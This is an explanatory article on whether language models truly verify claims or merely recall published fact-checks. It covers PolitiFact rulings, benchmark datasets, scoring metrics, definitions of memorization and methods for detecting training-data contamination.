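# Do language models verify claims or remember published fact-checks? Measuring fact-checking ability on past claims

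## How language models are tested on past fact-checks

Fact-checking is a branch of journalism in which reporters find out whether a public statement is true and publish the answer with the evidence. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that tracks the field. Many of these projects sum up an article in a ruling, a short label such as "False" or "Mostly True".

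Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also label claims. In the usual test, a model labels claims that fact-checkers have already ruled on, and researchers count how often its label, the verdict, agrees with the published ruling. But many of these rulings have been on the open web for years, and developers gather training text from there. Agreement may therefore mean that the model can check a claim, or only that it learned the ruling in training.

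### From a Facebook post to a ruling

On 8 July 2024, a Facebook post claimed that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on farmland owned by Bill Gates. Three days later PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site founded in 2007, rated the claim False in *No, McDonald's french fries don't all come from potatoes* (Tuquero, 2024). A magazine that tracks large landowners lists a farm in Washington state among Gates's holdings, and McDonald's names that farm as a potato supplier. But the company's American website also names two other growers with no known tie to Gates, and McDonald's UK buys from at least 110 British suppliers. McDonald's did not respond to a request for comment.

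The reporter does not settle the ruling alone. A panel of at least three editors does, according to Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, and the panel goes by the information that was available when the speaker made the claim. PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six steps:

- **True**: accurate, with nothing significant left out.
- **Mostly True**: accurate, but in need of clarification or context.
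- **Half True**: partly accurate, but misleading or out of context.
- **Mostly False**: some element of truth in a mostly inaccurate statement.
- **False**: inaccurate.
- **Pants on Fire**: inaccurate and ridiculous.

Older data sets contain the label "Barely True", which PolitiFact renamed "Mostly False" in 2011 (*In Crowd Veritas*, 2025).

A single word can change a ruling. Snopes, another fact-checking site, looked at a milder meme, which said that Gates owns land that grows potatoes for McDonald's fries, and called it factual. The Facebook post is false because of the word "exclusively". A model that has learned only to associate Gates and McDonald's with debunked memes would get one of these two claims wrong.

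Researchers can collect thousands of such articles with software, thanks to a tagging format called ClaimReview. The publisher adds a few lines of code to the article, which let software extract the claim, the speaker and the ruling. Duke Reporters' Lab's *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database* traces the format to 2015, when Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, wanted Google to highlight fact-checks in its search results. Publishers have since tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks, according to Poynter (2025). Google has decided to stop displaying the tags in search, but the format remains an open standard. *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed*, by Google researchers Shapiro and Baumgartner, describes a feed of this data that anyone can download. The copy that Quelle and Bovet (2023) used in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with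 Large Language Models* held fact-checks from 454 organisations in 78 languages. Such data gives researchers rulings to compare a model's answers with, but it presumably also makes it easy for claims and their rulings to end up together in a model's training data.

### The test sets and their labels

LIAR, a collection from 2017, contains short political statements with the labels PolitiFact gave them. In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) say it became a gold standard for testing systems on political claims, but warn that its test portion may well be in the training data of current models.

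Annotators wrote FEVER's roughly 185,000 claims from Wikipedia sentences, then marked whether Wikipedia supports each claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Papers often mention FEVER alongside datasets of fact-checked claims from politicians or Facebook, but no fact-checking organisation has ruled on FEVER's claims. A model's training data therefore cannot include published rulings on them, though it almost certainly includes Wikipedia.

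AVeriTeC uses real claims from published fact-checks. Its annotators broke each fact-check into questions, answered them with evidence from the web and assigned their own labels for how the evidence bears on the claim. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024) entered a 2024 competition built on AVeriTeC and, in *INFACT*, describe the dataset as a realistic benchmark for text-based fact-checking.

Researchers also build their own collections from ClaimReview data. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) combined an older multilingual set, X-Fact, with newer claims from the public feed to get 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated from 2007 to 2024. Each organisation uses its own labels, so the researchers converted them to a single five-step scale. "Pants on fire" became "False", and "Half-true" became "Partly False/Misleading", which doesn't mean quite the same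 thing. Some apparent model errors on such a set may come from this conversion.

### Pretraining and the knowledge cutoff

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in any passage. Quelle and Bovet note that the largest source of this text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Published fact-checks are web pages too, so they can end up in the training text without anyone adding them on purpose. What the model can later state from its weights alone, without being given any documents, is called its parametric knowledge.

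A language model's training data contains little or no text from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The cutoff was September 2021 for the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Xu and Yan list October 2023 for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

PolitiFact ruled on the french fries claim nine months after that second date, so GPT-4o should not have learned the ruling in pretraining. But the British organisation Full Fact had published *McDonald's french fries do not all come from Bill Gates* before the cutoff, on 28 September 2023, about a nearly identical post that people had shared more than 24,000 times.

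### Three ways to set the test

In a closed-book test, the model sees only the claim, usually with the speaker's name and sometimes the date, and has no access to documents or search. Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each of the six labels, and also let the models answer "uncertain". The model's correct answers in this test come from knowledge stored in its parameters or from guessing.

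Researchers can instead supply the evidence, and the difficulty of the test then depends heavily on what that evidence includes. For *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), researchers took PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims and removed by hand any analysis that postdated the claim, keeping only facts that already existed. The model still has to work out what those facts imply. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave the model much more help. Their system searched a database of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the closest matches. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's ruling, so a model that picks out the right summary can copy the label.

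With live search, the model looks for evidence itself. Quelle and Bovet had the model write a Google query, read previews of ten results, and either answer or search again, for at most three rounds. They removed PolitiFact's pages from the results because the model might otherwise find the ruling. This setting is the closest to what chatbot users get today and the hardest to control.

All of these tests use claims whose rulings are already public. Full Fact's reporters, by contrast, have begun asking several chatbots a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their own article on it, when Full Fact's ruling is not yet public. They found multiple errors, including chatbots that mistook fabricated images for real ones.

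### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the fact-checker's ruling. Accuracy is misleading when most claims have the same label, which is usually the case in fact-checking because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look wrong. If a test set has 68 false claims and 32 true ones, a program that answers "false" every time scores 68% without reading any of them.

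Three further quantities expose it. Recall for a label is the share of claims with that ruling that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right. F1 combines the two for each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and is zero for a label the model never gets right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table sets the constant "false" beside an invented model that makes a real attempt and reaches the same accuracy.

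| | Always "false" | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it gets right (of 68) | 68 | 48 |
| True claims it gets right (of 32) | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Recall, "false" | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Recall, "true" | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| F1, "false" | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| F1, "true" | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The effect is just as large with real data. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, of which 1,958 were false or mostly false. The model's recall was 0.923 on those and 0.522 on the true and mostly true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89%, lower than the 91% it would have scored by answering "false" every time. Its macro-F1 was higher, at 0.698 compared with about 0.48 for the constant answer.

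Macro-F1 still does not rule out every kind of guessing, because the speaker's name is also a clue. In the PolitiFact data behind *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), fact-checkers had judged 1,035 of the 1,082 statements from the source "Viral image" to be false, while 53% of Barack Obama's statements counted as true. A model that sees who made each claim can guess "false" for some speakers and "true" for others, and so earn a respectable score on both labels.

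Refusals also make accuracy harder to interpret. Saju and colleagues report that GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models they tested, reached 73% accuracy but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Both figures can be correct only if the accuracy covers just the claims it answered. It therefore gave a correct verdict on roughly 42% of the whole set.

### Early scores, and what they leave open

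Emma Hoes and colleagues produced the first large closed-book result in 2023. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models about 12,000 PolitiFact claims and reduced PolitiFact's rulings to true or false. DeVerna and colleagues later reported the model's accuracy as nearly 70%, while Saju and colleagues reported it as 72% of 12,784 statements. The result impressed people at the time, and some took it as a sign that such models could soon lighten fact-checkers' work.

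Accuracy in the same study was much lower on the full six-step scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite accuracies between 10%, for claims rated True, and 47%, for claims rated Mostly True. Many of the errors were probably only one step off, and such errors disappear when the six labels are merged into two. In PolitiFact's own trial of 40 claims, ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's rating about half the time. Two of the claims attributed invented quotations to politicians, and PolitiFact had rated both False because there was no evidence that anyone had said them. ChatGPT called one categorically false and refused to rate the other.

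Standard models without search still scored low in DeVerna and colleagues' larger study of 15 models and more than 6,000 claims. Their macro-F1 was only 0.1 to 0.3 on six labels, where random guessing on a balanced set would give about 0.17. The models could also answer "not enough information", which may explain part of the shortfall. With the summaries that included the ruling, GPT-4o reached 0.90. Evidently, the models without search could not recall PolitiFact's exact label for most claims. That does not rule out memory as the source of their correct answers, and it is even weaker evidence against memory in two-label tests, where vaguely recalling that somebody debunked the story is enough.

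Quelle and Bovet (2023) warned that without added context, a correct verdict may reflect retained training examples, which will not carry over to claims nobody has checked yet. If a model with web access labels the Facebook post about the french fries "false", it gets full marks however it reached that verdict. It may have opened McDonald's supplier pages and found growers other than Gates. It may have picked up one of several published rulings. Sellers (2024), in *FACT CHECK*, also rated the claim False four days after PolitiFact did, based on a denial from the Gates Foundation. Or the model may have guessed, since a Facebook post about Bill Gates and food that contains the words "every single" is likely to be false.

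## Four ways to reach a correct verdict

A model can reach a correct verdict on the Facebook post about McDonald's fries in four ways. It can repeat a ruling from its training text, which gives a memorized verdict. If its training text contained no such ruling, it may still have learned that the company buys from several growers, and can work out the verdict from this parametric knowledge. Without any relevant knowledge, it can guess from the wording or from how often such posts are false. It verifies the claim only if it reads the supplier pages and labels the claim based on their contents.

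These routes differ in what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The most useful definitions of memorization and verification both use this difference. In practice, a model may combine routes, for example by partly remembering a debunking, knowing one relevant fact, and otherwise relying on a general tendency to judge Facebook posts false.

### Memorization: the same model without the ruling

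Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization by comparing models that saw a document in training with models that did not. Let A be the training procedure, S a random part of the training data, and M(A(S), x) a measure of how well the resulting model does on document x. Then

mem(x) = (average of M(A(S), x) when S contains x) − (average of M(A(S), x) when S does not contain x).

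Their M is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For fact-checking, M would naturally be the share of verdicts that match the ruling. Suppose that models trained on a ruling reproduce it 95% of the time, and that models that never saw it still get the claim right 70% of the time, by guessing or by using related facts. Memorization then accounts for the difference, 0.25.

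A thought experiment in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows why the subtraction matters. An English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart and recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have predicted much of it from knowing the language, so less of that speaker's recital is memorization. Similarly, a model that gives the right ruling may have needed the published ruling a lot, a little or not at all.

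To estimate the quantity, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. News reports of specific events often had middling to high scores, while near-copies of a template scored close to zero. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored about 0.036 each, because models not trained on one of them had learned the pattern from other near-copies.

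The definition is awkward for fact-checks because near-copies get low scores. If PolitiFact's article on the fries were missing from the training data but Full Fact's were still there, the verdict would probably not change. Under the definition, the model has memorized neither article, even if its verdict comes entirely from published rulings. A more suitable test for fact-checking would remove every document that states the ruling and keep those that only report the underlying facts.

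Nobody can realistically compute this for a large commercial model. It would mean retraining the model many times without the documents in question, and even one training run at that scale is very expensive. Outsiders usually cannot see the training data, so they cannot find the documents to remove. The developer can see the data, but would still have to find every news story, forum post and translation that repeats the ruling.

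Ghosh and colleagues found an estimate that takes less compute, but for artificial languages with known grammars. To measure the effect of a string, they could use an unseen string of the same frequency as a stand-in. It is hard to say what could stand in for a PolitiFact ruling.

Their experiments also show that the order in which strings count as memorized depends on the measure. They followed three strings of different frequency through the training of Mistral-7B, an open model. When "memorized" meant that the model reproduced a string better than a fixed threshold, the most frequent string qualified first, on the sixth pass through the data, and the rarest last, on the twelfth. Counterfactual memorization reversed the order, and so did the researchers' own stricter measure, contextual memorization, which compares the trained model with the best result that a model trained without the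 string reaches at any point in its training. The most frequent string was easy to reproduce early on, but it was also the one the model could best have predicted without seeing it. A famous debunking may well be similar, in that the model can easily recite it but doesn't need it to reach the verdict.

Researchers who study commercial models therefore have to rely on indirect tests of whether a ruling was in the training data. These tests can suggest that it was, but they don't indicate what the model would have answered without it.

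### Verification: the same model with other evidence

The matching definition of verification is that a model verifies a claim if a relevant change in the evidence, with the model and the claim kept the same, would have changed its verdict. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won one in July 2019. A system that reads her Wikipedia page should accept the claim before the page is updated and reject it afterwards, while a system that answers from memory gives the same answer both times.

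A model can pass this test and still be a poor checker. *When Verification Fails* (2026) says a claim should be accepted only if the evidence positively supports it, and tests models on clinical trial texts, scientific tables and charts. The models tended to accept a claim when its most prominent part had support, without checking the remaining conditions. Given evidence that Gates owns the farm in Washington state and that McDonald's buys from it, such a model would accept the Facebook post. Its verdict would depend on the evidence but would be wrong, because the model didn't check the word "exclusively".

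The table shows what should happen to a verdict that rests on one route alone.

| Route | If every copy of the ruling had been missing from training | If the documents in front of the model pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the ruling | May change | Stays the same |
| Recalling facts that settle the claim | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Guessing from wording or base rates | Stays the same | Stays the same |
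| Weighing evidence | Stays the same | Changes |

Recalled facts and guesses have identical rows in the table, so researchers have to change the claim itself to tell them apart. For instance, they could use the milder meme about Gates's potatoes that Snopes called factual. A model that only guesses will probably reject that meme too.

### Labels without evidence

Research on guessing predates chatbots. In 2019 Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims as supported, refuted or undecided without showing it the Wikipedia evidence. Always giving the same label would have scored about 33%. BERT scored 61.7%, only 8 points below a leading system that read the evidence.

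BERT could classify many claims without seeing evidence in large part because of how FEVER's annotators wrote the false ones. They altered true claims, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 87% of those of "refused to" were in refuted claims. BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, so the researchers checked whether knowledge of the world explained its accuracy instead. They trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over the 33% expected by chance evidently came from the claims' wording.

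They then built a test in which the wording of a claim gives no clue to the verdict. They took 239 claim-evidence pairs and, for each, wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that expressed a contrary fact. Combining old and new gave 956 pairs, in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A system that ignores the evidence is therefore right exactly half the time. Three systems that scored 81% to 86% on ordinary FEVER pairs scored 56% to 59% on this test. All three received the evidence in both tests but evidently made little use of it.

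*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compares a model that saw only the claim with one that also saw an accompanying text, using PolitiFact claims from Liar-Plus, an extended version of the LIAR collection. The claim-only model did better, scoring 28.7% against 20.5% with the full set of labels and 72.6% against 70.5% with two labels. The paper explains that the accompanying text in Liar-Plus isn't really evidence. On FEVER, where the accompanying text is evidence, including it raised accuracy from 61.5% to 88.9%.

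These older systems learned their shortcuts from thousands of labelled examples in the same dataset. A chatbot given only a claim hasn't had this training, but it has its own biases. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, to call 2,554 AVeriTeC claims true or false without evidence. They then replaced names, places and dates with placeholders and asked again. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but answering "false" every time would have scored 67.9%. Without those details, the model mostly answered "false", and it correctly labelled only 13% of the true claims, down from 42%.

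A model may have picked up this tendency from training on thousands of fact-checks, most of which rule against the speaker. So even a guess can depend on published rulings, though not on the ruling for the claim being checked.

### A ruling that PolitiFact withdrew

On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made and came from a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire the next day. Its article, *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020), relied on researchers who said the virus's genome ruled out manipulation.

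On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact said in an editor's note that scientists now disputed that assertion more widely, so it was removing the check from its database until it had reviewed the matter more thoroughly. In the meantime it considered the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute. Later that month President Biden said that American intelligence agencies considered two scenarios likely, a jump from animals to humans and a laboratory leak, and Facebook reversed its ban on such posts, according to the News Literacy Project's *The media’s dismissal of the Wuhan lab theory*. The claim that the virus leaked is different from Yan's, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory. Funke had already written in the original article that the evidence did not rule this out.

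The archived page still contains the full text, including "Pants on Fire". A model that gives Yan's claim that label today is almost certainly recalling the ruling, because PolitiFact no longer thinks the evidence supports it. The label "False" would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the scientists' statements from 2020 and reasoned from those instead of recalling the ruling. A model that weighed current documents would presumably answer that the question is unsettled. A test set from before the note would count that answer as an error and the memorized verdict as correct.

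A related article, *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’* (Kim, 2021), rated a claim from the website WorldNetDaily as False in February 2021. The page has an editor's note from the same day in May, but it still displays the label. Software that collects only labels would miss the note.

Lu and Setiawan use Facebook's reversal to argue that a model can also remember later events rather than a ruling. If asked what a careful checker should have concluded in the spring of 2020, a model may give a suitably cautious answer only because its training data included news from 2021.

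### "False" and "Pants on Fire"

Adair's definitions of False and Pants on Fire differ only in that a Pants on Fire claim is also ridiculous. Supplier lists and genome studies can show that a claim is inaccurate, but they can hardly settle whether it is ridiculous, because that is for PolitiFact's editors to judge.

Some researchers therefore merge the two labels. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) does so for 23,495 PolitiFact claims, on the grounds that only truthfulness is of interest, and *Recon, Answer, Verify* also merges them. Merging makes the task fairer but removes a useful clue about memorization, because a model that reliably told the two labels apart without help would probably be remembering them.

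The clue is not perfect. PolitiFact gave a Pants on Fire rating to the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", and a reader might have guessed the rating from the wording.

In the large study by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o had trouble with the "Pants on Fire" label even when it had web search and summaries of PolitiFact articles that ended with the ruling. It correctly labeled at least 93% of the claims under each of the other five labels, but only 64% of the 821 Pants on Fire claims. It was right whenever it used the label. The search for summaries worked less well for Pants on Fire claims, so the model probably often lacked the ruling and answered "False" instead.

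Without search or summaries, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact label on 27% of the 6,137 claims. Answering "False" every time would have scored 31%. The best model without search, OpenAI's o1, reached 42%.

### Reasons written after the verdict

Many tests ask the model to justify its verdict. A good justification doesn't prove that the model verified the claim, because a model that remembers the ruling can write one afterwards. For example, a model might remember that the claim about the fries is false, receive a list of suppliers, and correctly write that the list shows several growers, even though the list played no part in its verdict.

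Citations do not remove this problem. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts short statements of evidence, called premises, from 13,106 PolitiFact articles. A model receives the premises for a claim and must return a verdict with a brief justification that cites, by number, the premises it used. The paper treats the share of premises cited as a measure of evidence use. The citations show which premises fit the model's explanation, but not whether those premises led to the verdict. Because all the claims come from PolitiFact, the model may have known the answer before it read the premises.

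The definition of verification suggests a different test, which is to remove or reverse the premise that the model cites and ask again. If the model keeps its verdict and merely finds another reason, this is evidence that the verdict did not depend on the cited premise. However, when there are several sufficient reasons against a claim, a careful checker would also keep the verdict after losing one of them.

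### Whether stored facts count

Few people would count recalling a ruling as fact-checking. Recalling facts is more contentious, because the model still works out a verdict from those facts, and the only unusual part is that they come from its memory.

Schuster and colleagues want tests in which a system cannot rely on world knowledge alone, because the truth of some claims changes over time, as with Halep's title. Many current tests follow the same idea. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three open models check each scientific claim against five retrieved sentences and are instructed to use nothing else. If the sentences neither support nor refute the claim, the right answer is "Not Enough Evidence", even if the model could correctly label the claim true from memory. On this view, the task is to judge what the evidence supports, so a model that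 answers from memory has used the wrong method even when its answer is correct.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) study the opposite case in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They propose treating fact-checking from stored knowledge as a task in its own right. The model must estimate the probability that a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" is true, without documents or search. They argue for this partly because search is slow and returns irrelevant or misleading pages, which can cause a model to misjudge a claim it would otherwise have judged correctly.

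They compared 18 methods on nine datasets with three small open models. The simplest method is to ask the model whether the claim is true. Their own method, INTRA, instead uses the activations in the model's middle layers while it processes the claim. A simple classifier estimates from each layer whether the claim is true, and INTRA combines the estimates. The score measures how well a method ranks false claims above true ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

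| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the small models, no search | 72.0 |
| INTRA, no search | 73.3 |
| Asking the small models, with five Google snippets | 77.5 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, no search | 84.0 |

So search still helped the small models. INTRA matched it on only one of the three, Llama 3.1, though in roughly a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, a large model, did better without search than the small models did with it, so stored knowledge is clearly useful.

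It is less clear how much of this is knowledge of facts. Two of the nine datasets, AVeriTeC and X-Fact, take their claims from fact-checkers, so some of the correct answers there may be memorized verdicts. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect contamination in the datasets whose claims are built from templates. Their experiments measure whether the model can tell true claims from false ones, but do not separate recalled verdicts from recalled facts.

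Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, take a position between the two. They first ask a model about each claim several times without evidence, to see whether its initial answer is correct and stable. Then they show it evidence. The model should give up a wrong answer when the evidence is accurate and keep a correct one when the evidence is misleading. When its initial answers were correct and consistent, DeepSeek-V3 kept its answer despite falsified evidence in 72% of cases, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B.

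Sun and colleagues count this persistence as a merit, and it often is, since search results do contain falsehoods. But under the definition of verification above, a verdict that ignores the documents counts against the model. The claims in this part of their study also come from collections that include PolitiFact and Snopes, so the correct view that the model keeps to may be a ruling it has read. In that case, the test rewards the model for confidently repeating the ruling.

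Human fact-checkers also rely on what they already know. A reporter who reads that all McDonald's fries come from one man's land knows that large companies rarely depend on one supplier and often publish supplier lists. The reporter uses this knowledge to decide where to look and to notice when a source seems off, then cites the lists in the article so that readers can check them. A verdict recalled from a model's weights comes with no sources to check, and readers can't tell from the answer whether the stored fact is out of date.

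Whether stored facts should count therefore depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to catch a chatbot's errors before users see them needs a fast check, and most of the chatbot's answers concern settled matters. For that purpose, a correct recalled fact is as good as a retrieved one. Even a recalled ruling has some use on a social network, where the same hoax returns year after year, but a database of fact-checks works better because its owners can withdraw an entry.

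A newsroom that plans to publish a verdict needs evidence that an editor can open and read, so a test for newsrooms should give no credit for facts the model cannot trace to a source. A test of how a model would do on claims that nobody has checked yet must exclude memorized verdicts from the score, since those claims have no ruling to remember. It can still count stored facts, because some new claims can be settled by combining old facts, although stored facts will not help with a claim about something that happened last week.

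## Finding out whether a ruling was in the training data

To leave memorized verdicts out of the score, testers need a way to tell which rulings were in the model's training data. Researchers have developed several detection methods, mostly for exam questions and programming tasks, and have rarely applied them to fact-checks. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) sorts such methods by the access they require. Some need the training data or the model's weights, others need the probability the model assigns to each token, and others need only its answers. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually have only the answers.

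### What "the model has seen it" can mean

The phrase covers three findings, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest form of contamination is that the claim was in the training data. Anyone who copied the Facebook post about the fries onto a web page may have put it there. A model trained on the post but not on any debunking learned nothing that helps it reach the right verdict, and may have become more likely to accept the claim.

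Showing that a ruling was in the training data requires finding a document there that both reports the claim and says a fact-checker found it false. A document that only reports the claim is not enough. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar distinction in research on other tests, between leaks of the question alone and leaks of the question with its answer.

Finally, the model may be able to reproduce the ruling when it sees only the claim. A model that saw the ruling in training may still be unable to do this. Quelle and Bovet found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without search scored extremely low when they had to give PolitiFact's exact category, although many of PolitiFact's articles had been on the open web for years. A model can also guess the correct label without having seen the ruling. In the 236,954 ClaimReview records behind *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding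 cynicism* (2026), fact-checkers had rated more than 75% of the claims false or misleading, so a model that always guessed "false or misleading" would be right about most of them.

### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to search the training data for the ruling's text, which is possible only if the developer has published the data. The usual way is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters.

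Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for exact strings that covers 46 terabytes of text. It includes the Pile and DCLM-baseline, two collections made for training language models, and three snapshots of Common Crawl from early 2025. To check a test item, they cut it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and computed

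η = (pieces that occur at least once in the corpus) / (all pieces).

An item counted as clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. Of the questions sampled from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline.

They then retrieved the matching documents and used a language model to sort them. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format, 2.1% appeared with the answer in ordinary prose, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In one of the 2025 snapshots, the share without the answer was 30.2%. For fact-checks, the same sorting would separate documents that only repeat a claim from those that also give the ruling.

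None of the 24 test sets that Xu and colleagues looked for consists of fact-checked claims. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that looked for fact-checkers' rulings in a training corpus. Such a study seems feasible, because DeVerna and colleagues collected the statement, ruling, dates and article text for nearly all of PolitiFact's archive up to October 2024, and anyone can search the Infini-gram mini index online.

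Exact search would still miss a lot, and it suits long exam questions better than one-line claims. The longest string shared by Full Fact's headline "McDonald's french fries do not all come from Bill Gates" and PolitiFact's "No, McDonald's french fries don't all come from potatoes" is 26 characters, so a search for 50-character pieces of one would not find the other. Full Fact's headline is also only 55 characters long, so just one piece fits into it and η can only be 0% or 100%.

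*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches in the other direction, starting from what a model writes. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The training data for the largest of the three models it supports contains 3.2 billion documents. The system finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and keeps the longest and most unusual. It then displays up to ten matching documents for each, usually within about five seconds.

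Searching the training data for a one-word verdict such as "False" would be useless, since the word occurs everywhere. The model would have to write an explanation, and a long match between that explanation and PolitiFact's article would suggest where the wording came from. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching text as the cause of the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence from training on another document or by combining common phrases.

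A match between a claim and the training data shows only that the model had a chance to memorize the text, as *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) points out in describing a search engine for a training corpus. The number of matches also matters, because models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times. A debunking that dozens of news sites repeated is therefore more likely to have been memorized than one that appeared only on PolitiFact's site.

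### Asking the model to finish the text

If the training data isn't public, a tester can give the model the first half of an item and compare its output with the real second half. This test requires no access to the model beyond its output. A long word-for-word match on an unusual text is strong evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on nine models with its own 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contain one factual error. It measured overlap with ROUGE-1, an F1 score from 0 to 1 for the words two texts share. No model scored above 0.155, and the paper concluded that current models had largely not seen the texts.

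The researchers are probably right that the texts were not in the training data, mainly because a commercial partner supplied them from internal material it had never released. The test scores are weaker evidence. Language models had reworded every text, so a model that had memorized an original would have continued it in the original's words and lost points. The researchers also had no comparison text that the models were known to have memorized, which would have shown what score to expect from a leak.

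The scores also depend on something other than memory. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 0.133 in its standard mode and 0.082 when it reasoned before answering. Both modes presumably have the same training data, so the difference must come from how the model writes in each.

For fact-checks, the result also depends on which text the tester cuts in half. A model that completes the Facebook post has probably seen the claim, while one that completes PolitiFact's article has probably seen the ruling. Failing to complete either is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them, because a model can easily remember that somebody debunked a story without remembering any of the article's wording.

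### Guessing a hidden option

A related test, called TS-Guessing (for "testset slot guessing"), hides a small part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. In the best-known version, the prompt gives a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden and indicates the correct answer, so knowledge of the subject helps less. Someone who has never seen the question would have trouble reproducing a particular wrong option. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites an early trial in which GPT-3.5 reconstructed missing parts of MMLU items with 57% accuracy.

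Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran the test on six models, hiding one answer option in each of 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time and got at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. In a second task, which hid the longest content word in the question, the models supplied the exact word 47.4% of the time. The researchers flagged a question as contaminated if a model got either at least half of the option's words or the exact hidden word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions.

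That figure is hard to accept as a contamination rate. The researchers assumed that a model that had never seen the questions would guess half the words of a hidden option about 5% of the time and a missing word almost never, but they did not test this on new questions. Options in the same question often resemble each other. One MMLU question, about a company that gives its customers longer to pay, includes the options "an increase in sales" and "an increase in the average collection period". If the first is hidden, a model that guesses "an increase in costs" gets three of the four words right. Missing words are often easy to guess too, since these models learn to predict words from context.

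One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, got at least half the words in 76.6% of cases, the highest rate of all, but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar take this to mean that it stored the gist of the questions without their wording. A technical fault, such as software misreading the model's answers, seems at least as likely, because even a model that had never seen the questions should occasionally guess an obvious word. Such a fault could also explain why DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of MMLU questions correctly in another of their experiments, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

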